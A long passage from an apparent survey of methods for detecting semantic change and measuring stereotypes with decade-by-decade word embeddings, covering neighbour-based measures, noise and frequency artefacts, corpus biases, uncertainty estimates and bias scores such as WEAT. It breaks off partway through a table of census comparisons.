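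Part-of-speech labels are a problem in English too. *HistWords*, the public release of Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky's vectors, gives the most common part of speech for each word in each decade. But *promise* is both a noun and a verb, and its single vector blends the two. If people began to use such a word more often as a noun, its vector could move even if neither the noun nor the verb had changed meaning.

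### Six words with known histories

The second test used six English words whose histories linguists already knew. *Actually*, *must* and *promise* were examples of linguistic drift, and *gay*, *virus* and *cell* were examples of cultural shift. This time Hamilton and colleagues compared the 1850s directly with the 1990s, using the Google Books vectors for all English. The three drift words changed more on the global measure, and the other three changed more on the local measure.

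The researchers explain the difference by distinguishing two relations between words. Words have a paradigmatic relation if one could replace the other, like *cell* and *dungeon*, and a syntagmatic relation if they occur together, like *cell* and *door*. A word's nearest neighbours are mostly words that could replace it. When *actually* came to signal attitudes, the words around it changed, which moved its vector, but the adverbs that could replace it may have stayed much the same. When *cell* came to mean a telephone, new words could replace it.

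If each word were a coin toss, all six results would be correct by chance once in 64 attempts. But the researchers chose the words by hand as clear examples of each type, so the result shows that the measures can separate clear cases but doesn't give an error rate for ordinary words. Kutuzov and colleagues also object to evaluating automatic methods on hand-picked examples, which they consider too few for a proper evaluation.

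### From a difference between measures to a cause

Neither test shows whether the measures respond to the cause of a change or to something that often accompanies that cause. The noun and verb test uses part of speech as a loose proxy for cause, and some words don't fit it. The verb *broadcast* moved from sowing to radio because of a new technology, while the noun *conceit* acquired its disapproving sense through repeated use in negative contexts. *Gay* is an adjective, so the extended version of the test groups the best-known example of cultural shift with the verbs.

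Verbs may also have high global scores for reasons unrelated to drift. Sagi (2010), in *Nouns are more stable than Verbs*, studied nineteenth-century British and American literature, starting from the idea that nouns should have steadier meanings because they are more concrete than verbs and involve fewer relations. *Words are Malleable* likewise finds that abstract words are more likely to shift than concrete ones. *Verbs Change More Than Nouns* (Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman, 2016) bases the finding in its title on a whole vocabulary rather than on examples selected in advance. Concreteness could explain why verbs score higher than nouns on the global measure, but not why they score lower on the local one.

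The reversal could instead reflect the kind of change involved. *Gay*, *virus* and *cell* each gained a separate new sense, which brings in a new set of neighbours. The three drift words changed more gradually. Examples of the other two combinations are easy to find:

| | Gradual change in use or associations | Separate new sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause inside the language** | *actually*, *must*, *promise* | *board* (a table, then the people around it) |
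| **Cause outside the language** | *Syria*, *woman* | *gay*, *virus*, *cell* |

The six test words fill only two of the four cells. If the local measure simply detected new senses, whatever their cause, it would produce the same results that Hamilton and colleagues reported. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to test words like *board* and *Syria*.

Studies of attitudes mostly concern words in the lower left cell. *Woman* has meant an adult female human for the last two hundred years, but its associations have changed as women's social and economic position has risen. *Diachronic semantic change in language is constrained by how people use* uses this example to explain that the distance between vectors reflects both dictionary meaning and connotation, and cannot separate the two. So the global measure also picks up cultural change.

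The local measure could easily miss a change in attitudes towards a social group. The closest neighbours of a word for a social group are often words for the same group or for similar ones. If writers became more hostile to immigrants, *immigrant*, *foreigner* and *refugee* might all move towards words for crime, while their similarities to one another hardly changed. The global score would then be high and the local score low, which indicates linguistic drift under the 2016 rule, even though the cause was a change in attitudes.

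Later descriptions of the finding differ on what the local measure detects. Hamilton and colleagues wrote that it captures "drastic shifts in core meaning", while Kutuzov and colleagues describe it as suited to slight cultural shifts. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* draws the underlying distinction in another way, defining a linguistic shift as one that adds a meaning while the old ones remain, and a cultural shift as one in which technology completely alters how people use a word. Some research assumes that each measure indicates a particular cause. *Anomalous diffusion analysis of semantic evolution in major Indo-European languages*, for instance, treats global change as a sign that drift plays a stronger role than culture, although it adds that a robust comparison would also need the local measure.

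Even if different causes of change fully explained the average difference between nouns and verbs, that difference would be little help in determining why any one word changed. Suppose nouns scored an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher than verbs on some measure, and scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same standard deviation. A randomly chosen noun would then score higher than a randomly chosen verb only 56 per cent of the time. Kutuzov and colleagues include identifying the source of a shift in their list of the field's unsolved problems.

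Evidence about what caused a change in meaning has to come from outside the word vectors. *The Pandemic in Words* compared the words people associated with pandemic-related cues and with control words before and during Covid-19. The pandemic-related cues drew a larger share of new responses than the controls. The timing and the control words connect the change to the pandemic, which a distance measure alone could not do. A study of attitudes could use the same design around a law, a war or a migration, though few social changes are as sudden as a pandemic.

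### Counting shared neighbours

A simpler relative of the local measure ignores the similarities and counts how many neighbours a word keeps. It is older than the 2016 paper, since Xu and Kemp had already compared each word's 100 nearest neighbours in the first and last years of the Google Books data. Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues (2021), in *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change*, turned it into a general method. If N₁(w) and N₂(w) are the sets of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours in two collections, its score is

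score(w) = − | N₁(w) ∩ N₂(w) |

The vertical bars denote the number of words that appear in both sets. A word that keeps 200 of its neighbours therefore ranks as more changed than one that keeps 800.

The main advantage of the neighbour method is stability. Gonen and colleagues trained vectors repeatedly on the same texts with different random starting values and compared the lists of most-changed words. They did this for tweets divided by the author's age, gender or occupation, or by day of the week, and for French and Hebrew tweets divided by year. The neighbour method gave more consistent lists than aligned cosine distance in every case, but its advantage became clear only with long neighbour lists, at about 250 neighbours.

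The lists are also easier to interpret. When the researchers compared tweets by younger and older celebrities, the top ten included *dem*, whose neighbours were spellings like *dese* and *dey* in the younger group's tweets and words like *democrats* and *primaries* in the older group's. The top ten from alignment had many names, such as *leo* and *cole*. Names are hard to map from one space to another, and they can move as a group, in which case their neighbours stay the same and don't explain the measured change.

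Seven of the ten words that aligned SGNS ranked as most changed had genuinely shifted in meaning. On the English fiction vectors from Hamilton and colleagues' earlier paper, the neighbour method ranked six of these seven among its top 100 words. The seventh, *wanting*, is a verb form, so its absence fits the idea that neighbour-based measures are weaker on verbs, though one word is slight evidence.

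A method that produces a stable list of changed words may be making the same mistake in every run. *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis* (2022) ran several methods ten times each on speeches from the 1990s and the 2010s, and neighbour counting was again the most stable. But the words it ranked as most changed include the Greek for *simple*, *deny*, *called*, *people* and *interested*, none of which is an obvious case of semantic change.

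Human ratings do not consistently favour either measure. On a list of German words rated for change over time, Gonen and colleagues found a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.59 for shared neighbours and 0.81 for aligned cosine distance. On a second German list, which compares general texts with cooking texts, shared neighbours had the higher correlation, 0.86 against 0.80. Each list has only about 20 words. Gonen and colleagues also used a score based on where these words rank in the whole vocabulary, and the two methods scored almost the same on each list.

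Schlechtweg and colleagues tested the original local measure on the words rated for change over time. With aligned SGNS vectors, its average correlation with the ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the global measure. They recommend the global measure wherever alignment is possible. Because the ratings don't separate cultural from linguistic change, this result shows only how accurately the measures capture the amount of change, and the claim about causes remains untested.

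Which measure works better may also depend on the task. *IMS at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) used cosine distance to rank words by degree of change, but used the local measure to decide whether words had changed at all, because that measure had done better on such yes-or-no decisions in earlier work. *SChME at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020) combined the two ideas by fixing a word's neighbours in one period and measuring how far the word moved from them in the aligned space. Unlike the original local measure, this one depends on alignment.

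Researchers have applied neighbour-based measures to vocabulary close to that of attitude research. *Evolution of emotion semantics* (2021) used one to estimate how much English and French emotion words changed in meaning between 1890 and 1990. The estimates were strongly correlated across neighbourhood sizes of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 words, with slightly lower correlations for 20. Researchers could check a list of positive or negative words in the same way before using it to score a social group.

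### Displacement and neighbour turnover together

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report both how far a word moved and how many of its neighbours were replaced. *Semantic Substrate Dynamics Theory* (2026) calls these translational and relational drift. Most of the studies use the two measures to describe changes in more detail, not to infer causes.

*Between Century and Poet* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2026) follows 20 words through 129,451 Persian poems. It aligns the vectors for successive centuries to measure each word's displacement, and compares the word's ten nearest neighbours to measure their turnover. Almost every word scored higher for turnover than for displacement, and the paper concludes that the meanings of Persian poetic words change mainly through their neighbours. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two scores have different scales. In a crowded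 part of the space, a small movement of a word's vector can replace all ten neighbours.

The more useful result is that *mey*, a word for wine, changed in use more than any other word studied over the centuries, while *baadeh*, another word for wine, was among the most stable. A researcher studying attitudes to wine would reach different conclusions depending on which word they chose.

*AETAS*, a study of London court records, found even higher turnover. Between the 1750s and the 1850s, *justice* moved by 0.57 and kept none of its five nearest neighbours. When each word's 20 nearest neighbours were compared, the average overlap was 0.044, measured as shared neighbours divided by all the different words on the two lists, so a typical word kept fewer than two of its 20. But when the researcher divided the texts of a single period into random halves and trained vectors on each, *justice* differed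 between the halves by about 0.71 on average, more than it had moved between the two periods. Halving the text makes the vectors noisier, so 0.71 probably overstates the error in the main result. Even so, neither the displacement nor the lost neighbours are good evidence that *justice* changed its meaning.

The program in *Dynamics of Meaning* first flags a Sinhala word if the similarity between its earlier and later vectors falls a set number of standard deviations below the average. It then prints the word's five nearest neighbours in both periods for a person to read. With one form of alignment, it flagged 648 cases using word2vec vectors but only 274 using FastText, which builds vectors partly from the letter sequences inside words. The texts were the same, so many of the flagged changes depend on which software produced the vectors.

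The most direct check on neighbour lists comes from Cain and Ryskin (2025), in *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*. Using the *HistWords* vectors, they chose 150 words that had moved far between the 1950s and the 1990s and 150 that had not. They paired each word with ten neighbours from each decade and ten unrelated words, and 1,384 people rated how closely the pairs were related. The estimates below average younger and older adults and come from a statistical model of the ratings, so they can be negative:

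| | 1950s neighbours | 1990s neighbours | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words that had moved** | 0.21 | 1.15 | −1.07 |
| **Words that had not moved** | 4.39 | 4.33 | −0.39 |

People rated the words that had moved as more closely related to their 1990s neighbours than to their 1950s ones, as expected if the vectors had detected real changes. But they rated even the 1990s neighbours as far less related than the neighbours of stable words. For example, *icon* was paired with *brahma* in the 1950s and *click* in the 1990s. The words that had moved were also rarer on average, so some of them probably had large distances and odd neighbours because there was too little text to place them well in either decade.

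## How noise, word frequency and changing corpora imitate semantic change

The embeddings of rare words tend to differ more between decades than those of common words. Researchers disagree about whether rare words really change meaning faster or only appear to because their embeddings are estimated from so little text. This matters for studies of attitudes because many words for small minorities are rare. If rarity alone produces large differences, writers will appear to have changed their views of small groups more than their views of large ones.

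### Two proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues believed that the pattern was real. In the paper that introduced their vectors, they summarised how fast words change from one decade to the next in a single formula:

change(w) ∝ f(w)ᵃ × d(w)ᵇ

Here f(w) is the word's frequency and d(w) is a score for how many senses it has. The exponent a ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 across languages and corpora, so frequent words changed more slowly. The researchers called this the law of conformity. The exponent b ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, so words with many senses changed faster than equally frequent words with few. They called this the law of innovation.

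Read literally, an exponent of −0.30 means that a word ten times as common as another changes about half as fast, and −1.24 means that it changes about a seventeenth as fast. However, the researchers standardised the logarithms of the change scores before fitting the formula, so the exponents also depend on how widely the scores vary in each dataset. They indicate the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

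Dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has, so Hamilton and colleagues measured the variety of its contexts instead. They linked any two words that occur together more often than expected by chance, then scored a word higher when fewer of its neighbours in this network were linked to each other. *Mail* and *letter* both occur near *postage* and near each other, so *postage* gets a low score. The highest scores went to words like *yet*, *always* and *even*, which suggests that the score partly reflects grammatical function. It also rises with frequency (correlations of 0.45 to 0.8), so the law of innovation appears only after the regression controls for frequency.

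The researchers suggested that people may mistakenly use rare words in new ways, or may resist new uses of common ones. They also knew that frequent words look more stable in SVD vectors simply because larger counts contain less random error, so they based the laws on SGNS vectors instead. They expected that starting each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors would avoid the problem.

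### A corpus in which no word changes

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether the laws would also appear in text where no meaning could have changed. They drew 10 million five-word sequences from Google's English fiction for each year from 1900 to 1999 and grouped them by decade. They built one control corpus by shuffling the sequences across decades, as in the later test of temporal referencing, and another by drawing 30 random samples of 10 million sequences from 1999 alone.

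The average distance was smaller in the shuffled corpus than in the real one and about the same in every decade, as it should be. But it was well above zero, and it depended on frequency in almost the same way:

| | Real corpus | Shuffled corpus |
|---|---|---|
| **Correlation of frequency with change (SVD)** | −0.748 | −0.747 |
| **Variance explained by frequency (SVD)** | 67% | 56% |
| **Variance explained by frequency and number of senses (SVD)** | 68% | 60% |
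| **Variance explained by frequency (PPMI)** | 8% | 0% |
| **Variance explained by frequency and number of senses (PPMI)** | 9% | 4% |

Frequency may still have a real effect despite the nearly identical correlations, because a correlation does not measure how large the distances are, and the distances in the real text were larger. The regressions show a possible effect of 11 percentage points with SVD vectors and 8 with PPMI. However, most of the apparent law also appeared in text without any semantic change.

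The law of innovation held up less well in this test. With SVD vectors, the coefficient for the number of senses was 0.43 in the real corpus and 0.40 in the shuffled one, and adding the number of senses to the regression explained hardly any more of the real change. The test also weakened the case for a law that two of the three researchers had helped to propose in 2015, which holds that words for typical members of a category, such as *robin* among birds, change less than words for untypical ones.

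### Why rare words look unstable

A word's vector is an estimate from a sample of text, and two samples never give exactly the same estimate. Suppose x and y are vectors for one word from two independent samples, both scaled to length 1. The squared gap between them is

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

so the cosine distance is half the squared gap. For independent samples with the same average, the expected squared gap is twice the total variance of the entries. The expected cosine distance is therefore

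E[1 − cos(x, y)] = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + …

Dubossarsky and colleagues prove that, for vectors of any kind, the distance is zero only if there is no sampling error. They also prove that with raw counts, the expected distance falls as a word becomes more frequent.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a word can occur with m different context words, all equally likely, and each sample records n of them. The expected dot product of the two count vectors is n²/m, and the expected squared length of each is n²/m + n(1 − 1/m). Dividing one by the other gives an approximate cosine, and the distance is about

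(m − 1) / (n + m − 1)

| Context words recorded | One sense (m = 100) | Two senses (m = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **1,000** | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| **10,000** | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With four words on each side, 100 context words correspond to about 13 occurrences. The word in this example never changes meaning, but its distance falls from 0.50 to 0.01 as it becomes more common. A second sense with its own 100 context words raises the distance at every frequency, because the same number of observations is spread over more context words. Sampling error alone can therefore produce both laws.

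The size of the artefact depends on how the program turns counts into vectors. In the samples from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.915 for raw counts. It weakened to −0.295 after PPMI weighting, but strengthened again to −0.793 when SVD compressed the PPMI table to 300 dimensions. To find out why, Dubossarsky and colleagues compared each word's PPMI vector with its compressed version and found that compression had distorted rare words more than frequent ones. Presumably the 300 dimensions fit frequent words better because their rows in the table have fewer zeros, so a rare word's position depends more on chance variation in the sample. The researchers report similar results for SGNS.

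A word's frequency can also change over time. If newspapers hardly mention a group in one decade and discuss it constantly in the next, the early vector will be noisy and the later one precise, and the distance between them will include the early vector's error. *Semantic Change and Semantic Stability* (2019) lists mistaking changes in frequency for changes in concepts as a known weakness of embeddings.

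### What averaging recovers

The main reply to this criticism comes from *Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis by Lucas Rettenmeier. If random error hides the difference between real change and noise, reducing the error should make the difference visible. Rettenmeier trained 32 models for each of the 20 decades of COHA, aligned them and averaged them. The control corpus pooled all the texts and split them at random into 20 parts, which received the same treatment. The table gives the share of variance in change that frequency explained:

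| | Real, one model | Control, one model | Real, 32 averaged | Control, 32 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **word2vec** | 30% | 7% | 31% | 0% |
| **GloVe** | 61% | 45% | 62% | 25% |
| **FastText** | 20% | 11% | 35% | 8% |

With word2vec, averaging removed the effect of frequency from the control but left it intact in the real corpus. This is good evidence that rare words shift more in COHA. Even a single word2vec model showed a much smaller artefact than the SVD vectors of the 2017 test, which supports the original decision to avoid SVD. With GloVe, however, a substantial effect remained in the control even after averaging, so averaging does not work equally well for every method.

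The mix of genres and subjects also varies between the real decades of COHA but not between its random parts, so some of the remaining effect could come from changes in what the corpus contains. A rare word may appear mostly in a few kinds of text, and its vector will move when those kinds become more or less common. The law of conformity still holds as a moderate tendency in American English, but its cause is unresolved.

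The law of innovation has much weaker support. Rettenmeier did not retest it because the 2017 results had already shown that the number of senses added very little. *Subdiffusive semantic evolution in Indo-European languages* (Asztalos, Palla and Czégel, 2022) still describes the validity of both laws as debated.

Their own study shows how hard it is to rule out noise as a cause of a general finding. After averaging many word2vec runs for each point in time, they found that a word's squared distance from its starting point grows roughly as time to the power 0.45, whereas a random walk gives a power of 1. Words therefore seem to move away from their starting points more slowly than they would by chance. But an error in a word's measured position one year does not carry over to the next, so successive steps partly cancel, which also slows the apparent movement. Averaging over runs reduces the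 error from training but not the error from limited text.

### When the library changes

All these control tests assume that each decade's text is a comparable sample of the language, which is not true of Google Books. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) found that scientific books make up a growing part of the collection through the twentieth century. One sign is that *Figure* with a capital letter, as in a caption, overtook *figure* in the 1960s. Another is that mentions of years became more common, as they would if the books contained more citations. Most of the books came from university libraries, which helps to explain the trend.

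The collection also holds, in principle, one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a monograph that almost nobody read. A single prolific author can noticeably affect word frequencies. Even with a perfect method, the vectors would reflect what publishers printed rather than what people read.

A change in the mix of books in a corpus can move a word's vector even if no writer uses the word differently. Suppose *female* has the vector (1, 0) in novels, where it describes people, and (0, 1) in scientific books, where it mostly describes laboratory animals. If the scientific share of its occurrences rises from 10 to 40 per cent, its blended vector moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), a cosine distance of 0.11. A researcher could easily mistake this for a change in attitudes towards women.

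Hamilton and colleagues used fiction to look for new shifts because scientific terms dominated the list of most-changed words for all English books. Of the four English datasets that Pechenick and colleagues examined, only the second version of English fiction, published in 2012, was largely free of scientific text. The first version had the same problem as the full collection, although *Figure* became more common than *figure* about a decade later than in the full collection.

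In fiction, the cover advertisements that shifted *romance* in the SGNS vectors also put *special* and *cover* among the ten most-changed words in the SVD vectors. SVD was the most sensitive to such artifacts. PPMI tended to pick up general changes in style, and its most-changed words included *know*, *got* and *would*.

A word can also seem to broaden in meaning when a corpus adds a new genre, because the word's contexts become more varied. Tahmasebi and colleagues raise this concern about a method that measures how similar a word's contexts are to one another.

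Shuffling does not reveal any of these problems. It spreads the scientific books evenly over the artificial decades, so the trend disappears from the control and remains in the real corpus, where it looks like semantic change. Researchers need a second collection to detect this error. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* repeats its analysis of Google Books on the *New York Times* and compares fiction with the rest of the collection. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* repeats its analyses on older versions of the Google data. Agreement with a newspaper is stronger evidence than agreement between two versions of one collection, because the versions can share a bias.

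### Scanning errors

Researchers get most historical text through optical character recognition, software that turns images of pages into letters. Borenstein (2024), in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science*, names damaged paper, complicated layouts and difficult typefaces as sources of error. These are more common in old print, so word vectors trained on early text often contain more errors than those trained on later text.

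When text-recognition software misreads a word as something that isn't a real word, the correct word loses occurrences. In nineteenth-century American newspapers, the software sometimes read *slave* as *slove*, and a program that counts spellings treats *slove* as a separate word. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025) used FastText's letter-based vectors to find candidate variants, which people then checked.

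A misreading that happens to be a real word does more damage, because it adds false contexts to that word. In a Yiddish collection, *bur* (a boor) and *bud* (a shop) were close neighbours of *bukh* (a book). *A Part-of-Speech Tagger for Yiddish* (2022) reports that the occurrences the researchers checked were misreadings of *bukh*. Rare words are especially vulnerable. If the software misread one in a thousand of 100,000 occurrences of *bukh* as *bur*, it would create 100 false occurrences of *bur*, perhaps more than the number of real ones. In a study of insults or social types, better scanning could then look like a change in the reputation of the people those words describe.

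Borenstein warns that correcting text by standardising unusual spellings can erase dialect and historical usage, which may be what a social scientist wants to study.

### Different runs, different neighbours

Even with a fixed and perfectly scanned text, the vectors depend on the random numbers that start the training. Sommerauer and Fokkens examined how this affects a study of racism in *Conceptual Change and Distributional Semantic Models* (2019). Scholars describe a shift during the twentieth century from biological to cultural justifications of prejudice. Sommerauer and Fokkens derived 47 predictions about pairs of words from this literature, for example that *cultural* and *national* would move closer together. Using Hamilton and colleagues' published vectors, they confirmed ten predictions in at least one of two corpora, but only three in both.

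For each decade of COHA tested, they then trained three SGNS models that differed only in their starting values, and compared the 25 nearest neighbours of *racial*. All three models shared 11 of these neighbours for the 1900s, 14 for the 1950s and 18 for the 1990s. The decades contained 26, 29 and 33 million words, so the results became clearly more stable as the amount of text increased modestly. A researcher who trained only one model per decade might have treated all 25 neighbours for the 1900s as evidence about Edwardian ideas of race, although 14 of them were missing from at least one of the other two models.

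Results varied even more between different kinds of vectors. SGNS, SVD and PPMI shared only two to five of the 25 neighbours of *racial* or *cultural*. *Cultural* and *inferior* moved apart in SGNS and SVD but closer together in PPMI, while *cultures* and *values* moved closer together in all three.

The most useful check was a control word. In COHA, *immigrants* moved away from *races*, but *nurse*, which has nothing to do with ethnicity, did so in a very similar way. What looked like a finding about racism may therefore reflect a change in *races* itself, which perhaps came to refer more often to sporting contests.

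Larger collections reduce this instability but don't remove it. *Word Embeddings* reports on 128 FastText models trained on the Polish Wikipedia, which has 470 million words. The best and worst models' scores on a standard word analogy test differed by nearly 10 per cent. Rettenmeier recommends reporting the mean and spread of at least five runs.

### Error bars for vectors

Training repeatedly on the same text shows how much the random start matters, but not how much error comes from gaps in the text. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024) developed GloVe-V, a method that gives each GloVe vector a margin of error for having too few co-occurrences.

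GloVe chooses vectors so that the dot product of a word w and a context word c, plus two constants, comes close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count X. If the context vectors and constants stay fixed, finding the vector for w is an ordinary weighted regression, and statistics already has a formula for the uncertainty of its result:

C(w) = s² [ g(X₁) v₁v₁ᵀ + g(X₂) v₂v₂ᵀ + … ]⁻¹

C(w) is the matrix of variances and covariances of the entries in w's vector. The v's are the vectors of the context words that occur with w, g is the weight GloVe gives to each count, and s² measures how badly the fitted vector reproduces the counts. A rare word has fewer and smaller terms inside the brackets, so the inverse is larger and the margin is wider. Researchers can draw many random vectors from this distribution and recalculate a similarity or bias score with each one to see how much the score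 could vary.

In twentieth-century COHA, *surgeon* and *dentist* are both close to *doctor*, but researchers using GloVe-V could not establish which is closer (p = 0.10). The method also lets researchers keep rare surnames, which studies of ethnic stereotypes usually drop. Using only the most frequent Asian surnames exaggerated the negative associations in COHA, probably because names like *Mao* refer mainly to famous individuals. When Vallebueno and colleagues scored each decade separately, the bias showed no significant trend, so a stereotype trend reported without margins of error may not be significant either.

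Resampling whole documents and retraining shows how much a result depends on which texts the corpus includes, which GloVe-V does not measure. A common word that appears mainly in a few books will vary a great deal under resampling, even if its GloVe-V margin of error is narrow. A rare word used in the same way across many books can vary little under resampling but have a wide GloVe-V margin. GloVe-V works only for words with more distinct context words than the embedding has dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, only 36 per cent of words met this condition with 300 dimensions, against 96 per cent with 50. GloVe-V also treats the corpus as given, so it cannot account for scanning errors or changes in genre.

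Permutation tests work with any kind of vector. The researcher shuffles the dates of a word's occurrences many times, recalculates the change each time, and checks how often chance produces a change as large as the observed one. *Statistically significant detection of semantic shifts using contextual word embeddings* (2021) did this with vectors for individual occurrences of 97 words in text about Liverpool Football Club. Forty words showed significant change at the usual 5 per cent threshold, and 30 still did after a correction for testing many words at once. Among 40 words that human judges rated as unchanged, the correction reduced false alarms from eight to five.

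The correction is necessary because a 5 per cent threshold would flag about 500 of 10,000 unchanged words. But the correction also discards real changes, and in the Liverpool data it made the overall ranking of words less accurate. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) more simply adjusts each word's change score for its variance and number of occurrences, so that a rare word needs a larger shift to count as changed. *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth* (2026) also uses permutation, because no standard formula describes the distribution of sets of occurrence vectors.

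### Testing a claimed shift

Suppose a researcher finds that *immigrants* moved closer to words for crime in COHA between the 1900s and the 1950s. The following procedure combines Dubossarsky and colleagues' control corpora, Sommerauer and Fokkens's recommendations, and repeated training.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the words, the periods, the expected direction and the measure before looking at further results. Choosing the most striking pair afterwards makes any significance test misleading.

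2. **Match the texts.** Select the same proportions of fiction, newspapers, magazines and other books for both periods, and the same total number of words. Check a sample of pages for scanning errors in the words under study.

3. **Train repeatedly.** Train at least five models per period with different starting values, and calculate the average change in similarity. If the direction differs between runs, the claim fails here.

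4. **Build the control corpora.** Pool the documents from both periods, divide them at random into two parts of the original sizes, and train and measure in exactly the same way. Keep each genre's share equal in the two parts. Shuffle whole documents where possible, because shuffling short sequences breaks up books in which a word occurs many times and so understates the noise. Repeat the division, for example 99 times.

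5. **Compare the results.** Count how many of the 99 control corpora show a change at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by 100. If two of them do, the p-value is 0.03. With several word pairs, correct for the number of tests. Five models for each part would mean 990 control models, so a researcher with less computing power can use fewer runs, provided that the real corpus gets the same number.

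6. **Add control words.** Repeat the measurement with words of similar frequency that should not show the same change, such as *nurses* or *farmers*. If they also moved towards the crime words, the cause probably lies in the crime words or in the corpus.

7. **Change the corpus and the method.** Repeat the test on another collection, such as a newspaper archive, and with another kind of vector. Then read a random sample of the passages in which *immigrants* occurs near the crime words, since the vectors cannot distinguish articles that accuse immigrants of crimes from articles about crimes against them.

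## What decade-by-decade embeddings show about stereotypes

The similarity between a single pair of words, such as *immigrants* and *crime*, is an unreliable measure of an attitude, so most studies of stereotypes use bias scores. Several of the best-known studies calculate these scores from the word vectors that Hamilton and colleagues published for each decade, and some compare the results with censuses and surveys.

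### Four bias scores

A researcher might want to know whether *nurse* lies closer to words for women than to words for men. Let x be the attribute word, *nurse*, and let A and B be the lists of group words for women and men. The researcher scales every vector to length 1 so that the cosine of two vectors equals their dot product.

Mean average cosine similarity, or MAC, uses one group at a time. It is the average of x's cosines with the n words on that group's list:

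MAC(x, A) = [cos(x, a₁) + cos(x, a₂) + … + cos(x, aₙ)] / n

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, calculated this score for each group and then subtracted the score of a comparison group. The same difference is the core of the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017:

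s(x, A, B) = MAC(x, A) − MAC(x, B)

The original test compares two lists of attribute words, X and Y, such as words for family and words for careers. It divides the difference between their average scores by the standard deviation of all the scores:

effect size = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over both lists

Researchers studying change over time can also average s over one list, as Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) did in *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*.

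The relative norm difference replaces each list with its average vector, v(A) or v(B), and compares straight-line distances:

‖x − v(B)‖ − ‖x − v(A)‖

*Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) used this score. A positive value means x is closer to group A.

Projection places words along an axis. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019) built a wealth axis by subtracting *poor* from *rich*, *poverty* from *affluence*, *worthless* from *priceless* and so on, then averaging the differences. A word's score is its cosine with that axis. On an axis built this way, *golf* and *tennis* fall on the rich side and *boxing* on the poor side. Subtracting words for men from words for women gives a gender axis.

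As an invented example in two dimensions, let *she* be (1, 0), *woman* (0.8, 0.6), *he* (0, 1), *man* (0.6, 0.8) and *nurse* (0.96, 0.28). The average vectors are (0.9, 0.3) for women and (0.3, 0.9) for men. The axis is their difference, (0.6, −0.6), which has length 0.849.

| Score for *nurse* | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **MAC, women's words** | (0.96 + 0.936) / 2 | 0.948 |
| **MAC, men's words** | (0.28 + 0.80) / 2 | 0.540 |
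| **WEAT score s** | 0.948 − 0.540 | 0.408 |
| **Relative norm difference** | 0.906 − 0.063 | 0.84 |
| **Projection** | 0.408 / 0.849 | 0.48 |

The WEAT score is the dot product of *nurse* with the axis, and projection divides that number by the length of the axis. If writers began to use *she* and *he* in more similar contexts, the axis would become shorter. Halving its length would halve every occupation's WEAT score but leave the projections unchanged. Charlesworth and colleagues found a similar convergence. Across some 400 traits, the correlation between a trait's similarity to men and its similarity to women rose from 0.74 in 1800 to 0.94 in 1990. They suggest the overlap is so large partly because writers often mention men and women in pairs, as in "one for him and one for her". A WEAT score can therefore fall because writers use the words for the two groups more similarly, even if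 no occupation has moved along the axis.

The relative norm difference also depends on how scattered each group's word vectors are, because the average of widely scattered vectors is shorter than the average of tightly clustered ones. For example, a word vector of length 1 that is at right angles to both groups' averages has a cosine of zero with each. But its distance is 1.28 from an average of length 0.8 and 1.17 from one of length 0.6, so the word appears closer to the more scattered group. Garg and colleagues report that their score and a cosine version correlate at 0.97 or higher in all eight of their examples, but a correlation would not reveal a shift that affected every word equally. They also found that the scatter within most of their lists stayed fairly steady over the century, so serious distortion of their trends is less likely.

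All four scores compare vectors from the same period. They therefore need no alignment, as Sakai and colleagues point out.

### Occupations and the people who work in them

Censuses provide the best outside check on bias scores because they record how many women worked in each occupation at the time. Garg and colleagues took Hamilton and colleagues' SGNS vectors for the 1910s to the 1990s and chose 20 words for men, such as *father* and *uncles*, and 20 for women, such as *mother* and *aunts*. They then compared each occupation's bias score with US census figures, using the 1950 occupational categories for every decade to keep the figures comparable. They left out occupation words with a second common meaning, such as *conductor*.

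In vectors trained on about 100 billion words of recent Google News text, women's share of the workforce explained 50 per cent of the variation in scores across 66 occupations, and occupations with equal numbers of men and women scored close to zero. Women's share explained only 15 per cent of the variation when the scores came from modern vectors trained on web pages, and 11 per cent when they came from modern vectors trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. The Google News vectors were made with word2vec and the other two sets with GloVe, so the difference could come from the texts or from the software.

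For the historical vectors, Garg and colleagues fitted a separate line for each decade. The table gives the results for every second decade. The middle column is the predicted score for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, and the last column is the predicted increase in the score when women's share rises by ten percentage points.

| Decade | Variation explained | Score of a balanced occupation | Increase per 10 points |
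|---|---|---|---|
| **1910s** | 23% | −0.042 | 0.0048 |
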